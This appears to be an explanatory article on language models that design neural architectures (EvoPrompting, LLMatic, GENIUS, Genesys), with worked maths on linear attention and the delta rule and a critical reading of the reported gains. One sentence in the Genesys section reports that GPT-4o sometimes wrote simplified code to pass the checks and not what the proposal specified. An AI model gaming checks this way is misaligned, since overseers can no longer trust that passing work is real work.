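# Neural architectures discovered by language models: how new they are and whether people can explain them

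## What does it mean for a language model to discover an architecture?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing numbers through a long series of simple operations. Experts worked out most of the designs in use, largely by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that give part of this work to a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The language model writes code for a new design, a computer trains and tests it, and the language model uses the result to write the next one. EvoPrompting and LLMatic were early examples. In 2025, ASI-Arch applied the idea to the design of language models themselves.

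Saying that a language model "discovered" an architecture means at least that it produced a design nobody had specified beforehand and that the design beat a known one in a test. Readers often also take the word to mean that the design is new to the field, or that someone has learned why it works, but the test result doesn't establish either.

### Architecture, weights and scores

A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it applies and in what order. Engineers choose this plan before training starts, and it usually fits in a short program. The weights are the numbers those operations use. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to improve the network's predictions on example data. A modest-sized language model has about a billion weights. Training the same architecture on different text produces different weights.

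White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, write the search for a good architecture as one problem nested inside another. Call an architecture a, and call the weights that training finds for it w(a). The search then looks for the architecture whose trained weights give the lowest error on validation data, meaning examples that the network did not train on:

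minimise L_val(w(a), a) over all a, where w(a) minimises L_train(w, a)

L stands for loss, a measure of error. The inner problem is ordinary training, and the outer search has to solve it, at least roughly, for every architecture it considers, which takes a lot of computation. A landmark experiment by Zoph and Le in 2017 used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, according to an earlier survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018).

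A person can understand an architecture without understanding a network trained with it. They may know exactly how the design stores and retrieves information and have no idea what a particular copy has learned to store. Working out what a network has learned is just as hard when people designed the architecture.

Nobody can reliably tell from the code alone how good a design is. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents ASI-Arch, notes that the only way to find out is to train the network from scratch and test it. The basic measure for language models is the loss on unseen text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity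 of 16 means that the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers also report benchmark accuracy, the share of correct answers on standard sets of questions.

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) makes a typical comparison between designs, all with 1.3 billion weights and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The paper's own design, Gated DeltaNet, reached a perplexity of 16.42 on Wikipedia text, against 17.71 for its predecessor DeltaNet, the baseline in many later searches. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 55.3%, against 52.1% for DeltaNet. However, a conventional transformer, the standard architecture for language models, had a worse perplexity in the same study (18.53) but was clearly better than Gated DeltaNet at finding facts in real documents, with 37.0% accuracy against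 30.6%. Whether one design is better than another therefore depends on the measure, and the choice of measure affects what a search will find.

Training choices such as the learning rate also affect a model's score, so a good result may be partly due to those choices rather than the architecture. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, where a language model chose both, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) ran controls to separate the two effects and found that the gains came mainly from the architecture. Few search systems make it possible to separate them.

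### From a list of parts to a page of code

Automatic architecture design, known as neural architecture search, is much older than language models. Researchers have tried it since at least the late 1980s. Elsken and colleagues divide the classical method into a search space (the set of architectures the method can propose), a search strategy that decides which one to try next, and a way to score each one by estimating its performance. An evolutionary strategy, for example, repeatedly keeps the best designs so far and alters them at random.

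People define the search space by hand. They might decide that the network will consist of one small block repeated many times, and that each position in the block will hold one of a few standard operations. White and colleagues report that one popular space contains 423,624 architectures, another 10^18, and a third 10^35, but every one of these is a rearrangement of parts that people chose in advance. Both surveys criticize this approach because building human knowledge into the space makes good designs easier to find but makes designs that go beyond that knowledge harder or impossible to reach.

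It also obscures who deserves the credit. Elsken and colleagues describe a comparison on a standard image test in which the two best search strategies reached an error of about 3.5%, while picking architectures at random from the same space reached about 4%. Since random picks came that close, much of the quality must have come from the space itself.

A language model that writes code doesn't have to choose from a predefined list of options. *EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) replaces the search space with the language model's vocabulary, so a candidate can be any network that can be written in Python. Jeong and colleagues call the space of reachable architectures "essentially unbounded".

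In practice the freedom is narrower than that. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that language models' proposals often lean towards a small set of patterns from their training data. If so, human habits still shape the designs, but through the training text instead of an engineer's list. Jeong and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as their language models found strong designs quickly and then stopped improving. The team then had the language model divide its best design into interchangeable modules and gave those to a conventional evolutionary search. This reduced the error on one image task from 45.1% to 38.7%, though the extra search brought no improvement on two of the 17 tasks.

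Engineers design a classical search space so that every architecture in it runs. Free-form code may crash, or it may run but compute something that doesn't match its description.

### The propose-and-test loop

The systems differ a good deal in their details, but most of them repeat some version of the same cycle:

1. Choose parents. The system picks one or more earlier candidates, usually high scorers, as starting material. A candidate is a proposed architecture together with its code and test results.
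2. Propose. The language model receives the parents' code and scores and suggests a change. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Liu, An and colleagues also require each proposal to state why the change should help and which experimental outcome would count against it.
3. Implement. The same language model, or another copy of it, turns the proposal into working code.
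4. Check. Automatic tests look for faults before any costly training begins. The most important fault in a text model is a leak from the future: if the code lets a later word influence the prediction of an earlier one, the score will be spectacular and worthless. Many systems also reject slow designs. Liu and colleagues require each training step to take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.
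5. Train. The candidate starts from fresh weights, usually in a small version and on a modest amount of data.
6. Score. The system combines the test results into a fitness, the number by which it ranks candidates.
7. Record. Code, results and often a written analysis go into an archive, and the next round draws its parents from there.

The usual analogy is with breeding, where the language model supplies the variation and the fitness score determines which candidates are kept. Because selection depends on the score and not the rationale, a candidate with a good result becomes a parent even if its rationale is mistaken, and a candidate with a sound rationale may be discarded because it was implemented badly. A long run can therefore produce better and better designs without any person or model having established a correct explanation for them.

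### Attention and its fixed-size replacement

ASI-Arch and several of its successors work on one component of language models, the one that carries information from earlier words to later ones. In a transformer this component is attention. For each token, the network multiplies the token's current representation by learned weights to produce three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. The output for token t is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to that point:

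o_t = sum over i ≤ t of a_(t,i) v_i

a_(t,i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / sum over j ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the key, and the product q_t · k_i is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The exponential and the division, together called the softmax, turn these products into positive weights that add up to one. Because of the exponential, one good match can get more weight than many poor ones combined.

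Attention needs much more computation as texts get longer, because it compares each token's query with that token's own key and every earlier key. A text of T tokens requires T(T+1)/2 comparisons, which is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. People call attention quadratic because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

Linear attention avoids the comparisons with a piece of algebra. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set it out in its simplest form. If the softmax goes, the output becomes the sum of v_i (k_i^T q_t) over all earlier tokens, where the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that k_i^T q_t is just the match between key and query. The query is a common factor and can move outside the sum. What remains inside is a single matrix, a grid of numbers, which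 the network can update token by token:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

o_t = S_t q_t

The term v_t k_t^T is a grid of every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. Adding it to S stores the value under the key, and multiplying S by a query reads the memory. S stays the same size as the text grows, so total computation rises only in proportion to the text's length. Practical versions often apply a simple function to the keys and queries first, which doesn't change this structure.

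S is separate from the model's weights. It starts empty with each new text and changes at every token, while the weights that produce q, k and v stay frozen once training ends. The formula for updating S is part of the architecture.

The saving makes retrieval less precise, because sharp retrieval depended on the softmax. Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, even a store that kept every key and value would be no more powerful than the fixed-size matrix. Early linear designs performed much worse than transformers.

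### The delta rule

The additive memory's second weakness is that it never removes anything. Suppose the network writes the value 2 under a key of length one and later writes 5 under the same key, as it might when a text updates a figure. The second write adds 5 to the 2 already stored, so a read at that key returns 7, a number that appears nowhere in the text.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced the additive write with a version of the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960. The network reads what the memory already returns for the current key, S_(t-1) k_t, and writes only the difference between that and the new value:

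S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The number β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply. In the example, with β_t at 1, the first read returns 0 and the network writes 2. The second read returns 2, so the network adds the 3 needed to reach 5, and the memory then returns 5. If β_t were 0 for the second write, the memory would still return 2. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) states that, for a key of length one, a β_t of 1 overwrites the stored value and a β_t of 0 leaves it unchanged. DeltaNet is linear attention with this update rule in place of plain addition.

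The delta rule can still introduce errors when two keys are neither identical nor perpendicular, as is true of most pairs. Suppose the memory stores the value 2 under the key (1, 0), then the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one. The additive memory then returns 5 instead of 2 for the first key and 6.2 instead of 5 for the second. The delta rule at full step returns exactly 5 for the second key, but 4.28 instead of 2 for the first. Researchers call this effect of a new write on an older entry interference.

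### Gates and routers

A gate is a number that the network computes from the current input and uses to scale a signal. The step size β is one. Another common gate is a decay, α, also between 0 and 1, which shrinks the whole memory before each write. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

D_t = α_t S_(t-1)

S_t = D_t + β_t (v_t − D_t k_t) k_t^T

D is the memory after the decay, and the second line applies the delta rule to it. When α is 1 nothing decays, and this is the plain delta rule. When α is near 0 the network erases almost all of its memory, which is useful when a text changes subject. The table continues the example of writing 2 and then 5 under one key. Its last column shows what happens to a value of 8 that the network had already stored under a perpendicular key.

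| Update rule | Read after writing 2 | Read after writing 5 | The earlier 8, after both writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Additive with decay, α = 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Delta rule with decay, β = 1, α = 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The delta rule edits one entry and spares unrelated ones. Decay fades everything alike, whether or not it was worth keeping.

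Later human designs use finer gates. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes four of them in one notation. Kimi Delta Attention gives each component of the key its own decay, and Gated DeltaNet-2 adds separate gates for erasing old content and writing new content. Gated DeltaNet-2 reduces to Kimi Delta Attention when its erase and write gates are equal, and to Gated DeltaNet when the decays are equal too. A reader who knows one of these designs can learn the next from a sentence or two.

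A router is a set of gates that divides weight among several parallel paths. A design might run the delta rule, a short-range filter and a direct copy of the input in parallel, then compute weights for each token, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and use them to add up the outputs. If the weights must sum to one, giving one path more weight leaves less for the others. Some designs instead use independent gates, which can all be fully open at once. Xu and colleagues found routers and gates throughout the strongest ASI-Arch designs, which is one reason those designs are harder to summarise than a single formula.

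### Four levels of understanding

People can mean very different things by "understanding" a design. In the most basic sense, a competent programmer can read the code and say which operation each line performs on which numbers. Any architecture that runs on a computer can in principle be understood this way, though long or cluttered code can be slow to read.

It is harder to state what the code computes in a form shorter than the code. For the delta rule, "replace whatever the memory returns for this key with the new value" is an almost complete description. Someone could read every line of an implementation, including the reshaping and hardware optimizations, without working this out.

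Beyond this lies a tested reason why the design performs better than its rivals. It is easy to mistake a clear description for such a reason. A home baker replaces the milk in a cake with yoghurt and, on the same day, lowers the oven by twenty degrees. The cake comes out moister. The baker can report exactly what went into the tin and for how long it baked, and still not know why the cake improved. Finding out takes more cakes, with one change at a time. (The eggs may simply have been bigger that week.)

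An ablation is a controlled test in which researchers or an automated system remove or change one part of a design, train it again and measure the effect. Each ablation requires its own training run, so some systems try to save compute. ASI-Arch compares closely related candidates from its archive, which differ in only a few components, and infers what each component contributed. This is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but when candidates differ in several ways at once, the comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences.

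Even a clean ablation shows only that a part matters, not why. To test an explanation, researchers need a result that it predicts and competing explanations do not. Yang and colleagues came close with a test in which a model must recall one fact from a long text. If decay helps by clearing out irrelevant material, it should help when the surrounding text is rich and do harm when there is nothing to clear. With repetitive filler around the fact, at about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet, which has no decay, answered 98.8% of questions correctly, while Mamba2, which has decay but no delta rule, answered 30.4%. With real essays around the fact, at about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet fell to 18.6% and Mamba2 reached 56.2%. Gated DeltaNet, which has both mechanisms, scored 91.8% with filler and 92.2% with essays. The experiment is imperfect because Mamba2 and DeltaNet differ in more than decay, but the explanation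 predicts the reversal between them, which a general claim that one design is "stronger" would not.

Plausible reasons for a design can also turn out to be wrong. Cerruti and colleagues thought that if one layer of a DeltaNet-style model could not store something properly, the next layer might benefit from receiving the error. They could state precisely what this modification computed, and it followed naturally from the delta rule, but it brought no improvement over matched baselines. Sending the value itself by a different route helped a little. Some automated systems now require reasons that can be shown to be wrong. The prompt in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), for example, includes a requirement to give a hypothesis about why each design should work and a criterion that would disprove it. Such a criterion is useful only if an experiment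 then checks it, and a good overall score does not count as that check.

The hardest thing is to predict when a design will fail before running it. For linear attention, geometry gives part of the answer. At most d keys with d components can be mutually perpendicular, so when a memory holds more than d separate facts, some of them overlap and corrupt one another, as the 2 that came back as 4.28 did. Schlag and colleagues inferred a limit of this kind from the mathematics in 2021. The limit doesn't fix the exact length of text at which recall starts to fail, since a trained network may ignore most of its input, but it does suggest that recall will get worse as the text gets longer. This happened when Yang and colleagues asked models to recall long random identifiers. DeltaNet's accuracy fell from 85.2% at about 1,000 tokens to 47.0% at about 2,000 and 22.4% at about 4,000. Gated DeltaNet still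 scored 84.2% at about 2,000 tokens, then fell to 27.6% at about 4,000.

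## How did EvoPrompting and LLMatic search, and what did they find?

EvoPrompting and LLMatic both date from 2023 and used language models that were weak by the standards of 2026. EvoPrompting used a 62-billion-weight version of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, after extra training on Python code. LLMatic used CodeGen-6.1B, a code-writing model about a tenth of that size. Neither model could design a good network when simply prompted to, so much of each system is there to get useful variation out of its model.

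### How EvoPrompting breeds programs

In a conventional evolutionary search, people write the rules for altering a design (mutation) and for combining two designs (crossover). Chen and colleagues used PaLM for both, without specifying what kind of change to make. Their prompt contains two earlier programs, each under a comment that gives its number of weights and its validation accuracy. The prompt ends with a third comment, which gives better figures than either program achieved, and the opening line of a new program, which PaLM continues.

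The requested size is always 90% of the smallest parent's, and the requested accuracy is 1.02 times the best parent's. If the smallest parent has 4,800 weights, for example, the requested size is 4,300. Each round uses ten such prompts and takes 16 continuations from each, so a full run of ten rounds produces 1,600 programs, including duplicates and programs that can't be trained.

The system then trains each working candidate for the same number of steps, with the same settings, and computes its fitness:

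fitness = −(number of weights × validation error)

Higher fitness is better, so the search rewards small networks as well as accurate ones. A network with 5,000 weights and a 10% error scores −500, which is worse than the −450 of a network with 2,500 weights and an 18% error. A useless network with ten weights and a 90% error would score −9 and beat both. Chen and colleagues therefore discard every candidate whose error exceeds a set limit before they compare fitness.

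The ten fittest candidates found so far become the parents for the next round. After that round, the search permanently removes them from the population, so the prompts keep changing.

Between rounds, the system also adjusts PaLM's output through prompt-tuning, which takes little compute. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains 16 extra vectors that are added to the start of every prompt. The training examples are candidates from the latest round that passed the error limit but did not become parents. The parents are used as examples in the prompts instead.

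### A test on very small data

MNIST-1D is a small variant of a well-known test on handwritten digits. Each example is a row of 40 numbers that a network must assign to one of ten classes. Chen and colleagues started the search from four human-designed networks, including two convolutional ones, which slide small filters along the input. A single graphics processor was enough to train each candidate.

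The best 20 networks from the full system had a better combination of size and accuracy than the human seeds. Many were orders of magnitude smaller than the networks from the comparison methods and made fewer errors. They were mostly convolutional networks with more layers, fewer channels per layer and none of the large, fully connected layers in the seeds.

Three controls showed that good examples in the prompt were essential and that tuning helped further. When PaLM saw only the original seeds and produced the same number of programs in one go, the results were much worse. When the system chose parents at random, progress stopped after about 200 candidates, and the final networks were no better than those from one-off prompting, even though tuning continued. With proper selection but no tuning, the search kept improving for much longer but ended at a lower fitness than the full system.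 *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* (2025) points out that Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of examples in the prompt.

All three controls used PaLM, so they can't show whether PaLM is better than ordinary random mutation. The paper's only relevant comparison is on NATS-Bench, a benchmark where the only choice is the width of each layer. EvoPrompting's networks reached 93.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Random search reached 93.03%, and a conventional evolutionary search 93.22%. On a harder set of images, EvoPrompting reached 45.15% and random search 45.42%. Chen and colleagues argue that the test handicaps their method, since PaLM had to write strings of numbers such as "64:64:64:64:64" instead of code. That is a fair objection, but it remains unproven that using a language model gives EvoPrompting an advantage over older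 search methods.

### Five message functions for graph networks

Chen and colleagues moved to a less familiar problem, the CLRS benchmark, partly because PaLM had probably seen many convolutional networks in its training data. The benchmark covers 30 textbook algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding a shortest path. A network receives each problem as a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) and learns to reproduce the algorithm's steps. The main score is accuracy on inputs larger than those in training.

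The baseline was Triplet-GMPNN, which Ibarz and colleagues had published in 2022. In a graph network, every node holds a vector and updates it using messages from other nodes. Triplet-GMPNN computes part of the message for a pair of nodes j and k by considering every possible third node i:

m_(j,k) = W · max over i of (a_i + b_j + c_k + p_(i,j) + q_(i,k) + r_(j,k) + g)

The terms a, b and c are learned transformations of the three nodes. The terms p, q and r are learned transformations of the edges between them, and g describes the whole graph. The network takes the maximum separately for each component of the vector, and a final learned layer W turns the result into the message. This suits problems such as shortest paths, where the best route from j to k may pass through some other node.

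EvoPrompting could change only this function. It began with nine human-written versions, most of which altered one detail of the original, such as replacing the maximum with a sum or leaving out g. Chen and colleagues ran searches on three of the 30 algorithms, then chose five of the resulting functions and tested them on the whole benchmark.

| Function | What its code does differently from the baseline | Number of weights |
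|---|---|---|
| QuadNodeMinMax | Uses four node terms instead of three, and returns the largest value minus the smallest | 3,224 to 33,944 fewer, depending on the task |
| ConcatRep | Represents each node, each edge and the graph by two vectors joined end to end, one from a single layer and one from a two-layer network | 44,056 more |
| TanhExpandTriplets | Adds g three times, and squeezes the maximum into the range from −1 to 1 before the final layer | Unchanged |
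| Div2Mean | Halves the node inputs, leaves out g, and takes the average over i instead of the maximum | 1,032 fewer |
| MaxMean | Raises any value below −100 to −100, leaves out g, and takes the average over i | 1,032 fewer |

Each function is at most about 30 lines long, and a programmer who knows the baseline can work out what it computes in a few minutes. No later system in this field has produced more readable discoveries.

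Some of the changes do very little. TanhExpandTriplets adds three identical copies of g, which is the same as multiplying g by three. Training could have achieved this by tripling the weights that produce g, so the squeezing step is the only substantial change. The halving in Div2Mean is redundant for the same reason. In MaxMean, the floor at −100 has no effect unless a value falls below it, which would be unusual in a network of this kind. Without the halving and the floor, Div2Mean and MaxMean are the same function.

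The paper describes MaxMean as taking the maximum of the triplet values and then their mean, but the code contains only the floor. The paper also doesn't mention that Div2Mean and MaxMean leave out g. The code is short enough that a reader can catch such discrepancies.

Both functions are also close to what the search started with. An average is a sum divided by the number of terms, so both functions amount to a combination of the seed that used a sum and the seed that left out g. Crossover is supposed to combine parents in this way. Chen and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so their results don't show which one helped.

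### What "21 of 30" means

At least one of the five new designs beat the baseline on 21 of the 30 algorithms. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because for each algorithm the paper compares the best of the five results with two measurements of the baseline, the published one and a new run by Chen and colleagues. If all the designs, including the baseline, were equally good and only luck decided the order, one of the five new results would still come first five times out of seven, or on about 21 of the 30 algorithms.

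The case for the new functions therefore depends on the size of the gains, which varies a great deal:

| Algorithm | Best new function | Its accuracy | Baseline, as published | Baseline, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | Div2Mean | 68.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% |
| Insertion sort | Div2Mean | 89.5% | 78.1% | 86.9% |
| Quicksort | Div2Mean | 85.2% | 64.6% | 84.7% |
| Articulation points | QuadNodeMinMax | 93.5% | 88.3% | 91.4% |
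| Prim's spanning tree | ConcatRep | 88.7% | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| Topological sort | TanhExpandTriplets | 88.1% | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Graham scan | MaxMean | 93.8% | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| Quickselect | QuadNodeMinMax | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The improvement on depth-first search is about 20 points over both the published baseline and the new run, far more than the reported variation between runs. On quicksort, the gain is 20 points over the published baseline but only half a point over the new run. The paper's main table contains only the larger figure, and the new run appears in an appendix. Quickselect counts as one of the 21 successes even though every network failed at it almost completely.

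The functions did transfer beyond the tasks used in the search, though. Depth-first search was not among the three algorithms used there, so selection on that task can't explain Div2Mean's result on it.

### LLMatic and quality-diversity search

EvoPrompting keeps the candidates with the highest fitness, which risks leaving only similar networks and getting the search stuck. *LLMatic* (Nasir, Earle and colleagues, 2023) uses quality-diversity search, which is designed to prevent this. The researchers choose a few traits, divide their possible values into cells, and keep only the best candidate in each cell. A new network competes only with the one already in its cell, so a small network with 80% accuracy can survive alongside a large one with 90%. The small network may later be the better starting point for further search.

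LLMatic sorts its networks by their ratio of width to depth and by the amount of computation they need. Chen and colleagues had decided against a quality-diversity method because they thought choosing suitable traits for the space of all possible networks was too difficult. LLMatic's traits are crude but easy to measure for any network.

LLMatic keeps a second archive for prompts. Each entry pairs a short instruction, such as one to add a layer, with a temperature, the setting that controls how random the language model's output is. LLMatic credits an instruction when the network it produced is added to the network archive, and it selects instructions with more credit more often. It also raises the temperature after an improvement and lowers it after a failure. Unlike EvoPrompting, which tunes its language model, LLMatic leaves CodeGen unchanged and adapts how it prompts the model.

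LLMatic's search begins with a minimal network of one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. LLMatic mutates a network by giving CodeGen the network's code and an instruction. For crossover, it gives CodeGen two networks that are close together in the archive and asks it to combine them. The search evaluates 2,000 candidates in total.

Nasir and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and repeated the search on CIFAR-10. Crossover alone gave the worst results, while mutation alone came close to the full system. Removing the archive of networks made the results much worse, and removing the archive of prompts had a much smaller effect. Most of the benefit therefore came from mutating a varied set of networks, and evolving the prompts too, which was the more unusual idea, contributed less.

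Nasir and colleagues call LLMatic's networks competitive on CIFAR-10, but they show the accuracy only as a curve in a chart next to EfficientNet-B0. EfficientNet-B0 is the smallest of a family of networks released in 2019, so it is a reasonable baseline for a compact design, but it was not the best network available in 2023.

LLMatic's other test used NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of 15,625 small image networks whose accuracy other researchers had already measured. The search chooses one of five standard operations for each of six positions, so CodeGen's ability to write new code hardly matters. The best networks LLMatic found ranked second for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), and eleventh for a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

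The catalogue is so small that the best of 2,000 different networks drawn from it at random would rank about eighth on average. If LLMatic used its full budget on this test, its ranks are not much better than chance. The CIFAR-10 ablations are better evidence that the method works, since they compare versions of the search on a task where the language model had to write the networks itself.

### GENIUS and the problem of memory

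A stronger language model worked with a simpler search method. In *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023) built GENIUS, a system with no population or archive. It gives GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, a list of permitted operations, returns the accuracy of each proposal and requests a better one, for ten rounds. On a catalogue of 6,561 networks, the results of its six runs ranked between 8th and 61st. The best of ten random draws would rank about 600th on average, so GPT-4's proposals were clearly better than random.

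The language models may have recalled good designs instead of working them out. Zheng and colleagues raise this possibility for GPT-4, because the benchmarks were public and could have been in its training data, and they couldn't rule it out. The same concern applies to PaLM and CodeGen, which were both trained on large collections of public code. Some later systems take precautions. For example, *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) removes dataset names from its prompts.

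GPT-4 could also describe its approach in words, which the 2023 code models were not used to do. When prompted, it wrote that the early parts of an image network should use simple operations and the later parts more complex ones. Zheng and colleagues found this intuitive but warned that they had no guarantee it reflected how GPT-4 had chosen its designs. Neither GENIUS nor LLMatic makes explanation part of the search, as *Can LLMs Revolutionize the Design of Explainable and Efficient TinyML Models?* (2025) observes.

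According to *LM-Searcher* (2025), another team in the same period had GPT-4 estimate how well architectures would perform and used the estimates to choose where a conventional search should start. The paper criticizes this generation of systems for needing a lot of hand-written prompting, which made them hard to transfer to new tasks.

### How far the results have aged

EvoTreeNAD, published in September 2026, starts without a seed network or a list of permitted parts. One language model proposes ideas and another writes the code. Its best network has an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues list 6.89% for EvoPrompting and 6.21% for GENIUS, but comparing these figures exaggerates the progress in language models, because both older results come from restricted catalogues of small networks. EvoPrompting's result is from the NATS-Bench test in which it could not write code. In 2018,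 a search without a language model had already produced NASNet-A, which had an error of 2.65%.

GENIUS did better on the full ImageNet collection, where it again chose from a list of permitted operations. Its two networks reached 77.8% and 78.2% accuracy, each 0.2 percentage points above the best earlier network that Zheng and colleagues list in the same class by amount of computation. EvoPrompting and LLMatic used smaller language models and showed that models too weak to design a network unaided could write working variants of a human design, some of which were better than the original on small tasks. A person can read EvoPrompting's successful changes line by line.

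## How does Genesys build and test new language-model designs?

EvoPrompting and LLMatic altered small networks for images and graphs. Genesys, a 2025 system from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, searches for new language-model designs. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes how the system divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and task. For each agent, Genesys randomly picks one of four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

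A language model is mostly one block of operations repeated many times, and Genesys designs only the block. Its search starts from five human designs:

- GPT, the ordinary transformer
- Mamba2, which keeps a fixed-size memory with decay
- RetNet, a compromise between attention and a fixed-size memory
- RWKV6, a modern recurrent network, which updates its memory one token at a time
- TTT, whose memory is itself a small model that goes on training as it reads

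Fitness is the average score on a set of standard benchmarks, taken over every model size at which the system has tested the design.

### Proposals and trees of code

The team chose a library of 297 papers on language-model design by hand and attached code to 185 of them. A proposer agent receives one or two parent designs with their test results, looks up related work in the library and on the web, and writes a research proposal. A reviewer agent then compares the proposal with earlier ones to catch repeats and scores it out of five. Only proposals that score at least 4 go ahead.

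The review marks are a weak guide to how good a design is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a proposal a mark of 3 or lower, and Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between mark and fitness among the designs that were trained. The rejected proposals were never tested, so the review may still have kept out worse ideas.

Genesys stores each design as a tree of code units. The tree for GPT has five units: the block as a whole, attention, a small feed-forward network, a normalisation step and a unit that encodes word positions. Every unit takes in one vector per token and returns a vector of the same size for each token, so the system can replace one unit without breaking the rest.

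In 75% of cases the system mutates one parent by replacing a unit and any units beneath it with newly written code. One mutation replaced the feed-forward unit of RWKV6 with a new kind of attention. In 20% of cases the system crosses two parents by building a new block out of units from both. In the remaining 5% it designs a block from scratch. As in EvoPrompting, nobody lists the permitted changes in advance, but the tree confines each change to a known place.

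### Why writing one unit at a time saves work

A planner agent picks the next unit to write, a coder agent writes it, and an observer agent judges whether the code is sound and follows the proposal. An automatic checker also runs the code. If the unit passes, the system freezes it and moves on. If it fails, the coder tries only that unit again.

Suppose a design needs five units, which is the median in Genesys's main run, and the coder gets each one right with probability 0.7. A coder that writes the whole program at once must get all five right together. The chance of that is 0.7^5, or 0.168, so it needs about 6 full attempts on average. With freezing, each unit takes 1/0.7 attempts, and five units take about 7.1 unit attempts. That is as much code as 1.4 whole programs. In general, if unit k succeeds with probability p_k, the expected numbers of attempts are:

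whole program at once: 1 / (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)

one unit at a time: 1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + … + 1/p_N

The chance of getting a whole program right in one attempt shrinks exponentially as units are added, while the expected number of attempts when writing one unit at a time grows steadily. If each of ten units has a 0.7 chance of being right, a coder would need to write about 35 whole programs on average to get one that works. Retrying each unit separately would take about 14 unit attempts, the equivalent of 1.4 programs. This assumes that the system can recognise a bad unit before the rest of the program exists. Genesys fills the gaps with placeholders so that the checker can run an unfinished block.

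### What the checker catches

Some of the checks only read the code, and others run it. For each position in a sequence, the checker changes every later token and confirms that the outputs up to that position stay the same. It also rejects designs with weights that training would never adjust. Finally, it trains the model for ten steps on Wikipedia text to check that the loss falls, that the adjustments to the weights stay at a sensible size, and that the design needs no more than five times the time or computation of a GPT model.

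Cheng and colleagues gave 100 proposals to several versions of the system and counted how many ended in code that passed every check:

| Version | Valid designs | Average lines of working code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 181 |
| Without the planner | 91% | 218 |
| Without the observer | 89% | 211 |
| Whole program at once, with the checker | 73% | 75 |
| Unit by unit, without the checker | 30% | 167 |
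| Coder alone, prompted directly | 6% | 49 |

The paper's abstract highlights the 86-point gap between the full system and direct prompting. Much of that gap comes from the checker, which reports errors for the coder to repair. Removing the checker lowers the score by 62 points, while removing unit-by-unit writing lowers it by 19. The coder working alone also averaged only 1.1 attempts per proposal, compared with 2.6 for the full system.

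The measured costs don't show the predicted saving. The full system spent nearly twice as much on language-model calls per proposal as the version that wrote whole programs. However, that version's programs were less than half as long, and many of the shorter ones were trivial, so the costs are not directly comparable. Writing one unit at a time mainly let the coder finish longer designs.

The average design is 181 lines long, not much shorter than the 220-line average for human-written designs in the library. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their system produces realistically complex designs. The line count does rule out trivial programs, but it includes useless lines, and programs of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are to follow.

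Automatic checks cannot determine whether the code does what the proposal describes, so another language model, the observer, judges this. Cheng and colleagues ruled out GPT-4o as the coder because it sometimes strayed from the proposal, writing a simplified version to pass the checks.

### The ladder of scales

Training every design at a useful size would take too much compute, so Genesys tests many designs as tiny models and fewer at each larger size. This assumes that designs that do well at small sizes tend to do well at larger ones.

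| Weights per model | Planned training runs | Tokens per run | Estimated processor-hours for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000 | 0.7 billion | 967 |
| 31 million | 400 | 1.2 billion | 777 |
| 70 million | 150 | 2.1 billion | 669 |
| 125 million | 40 | 2.5 billion | 780 |
| 350 million | 5 | 50 billion | not estimated |

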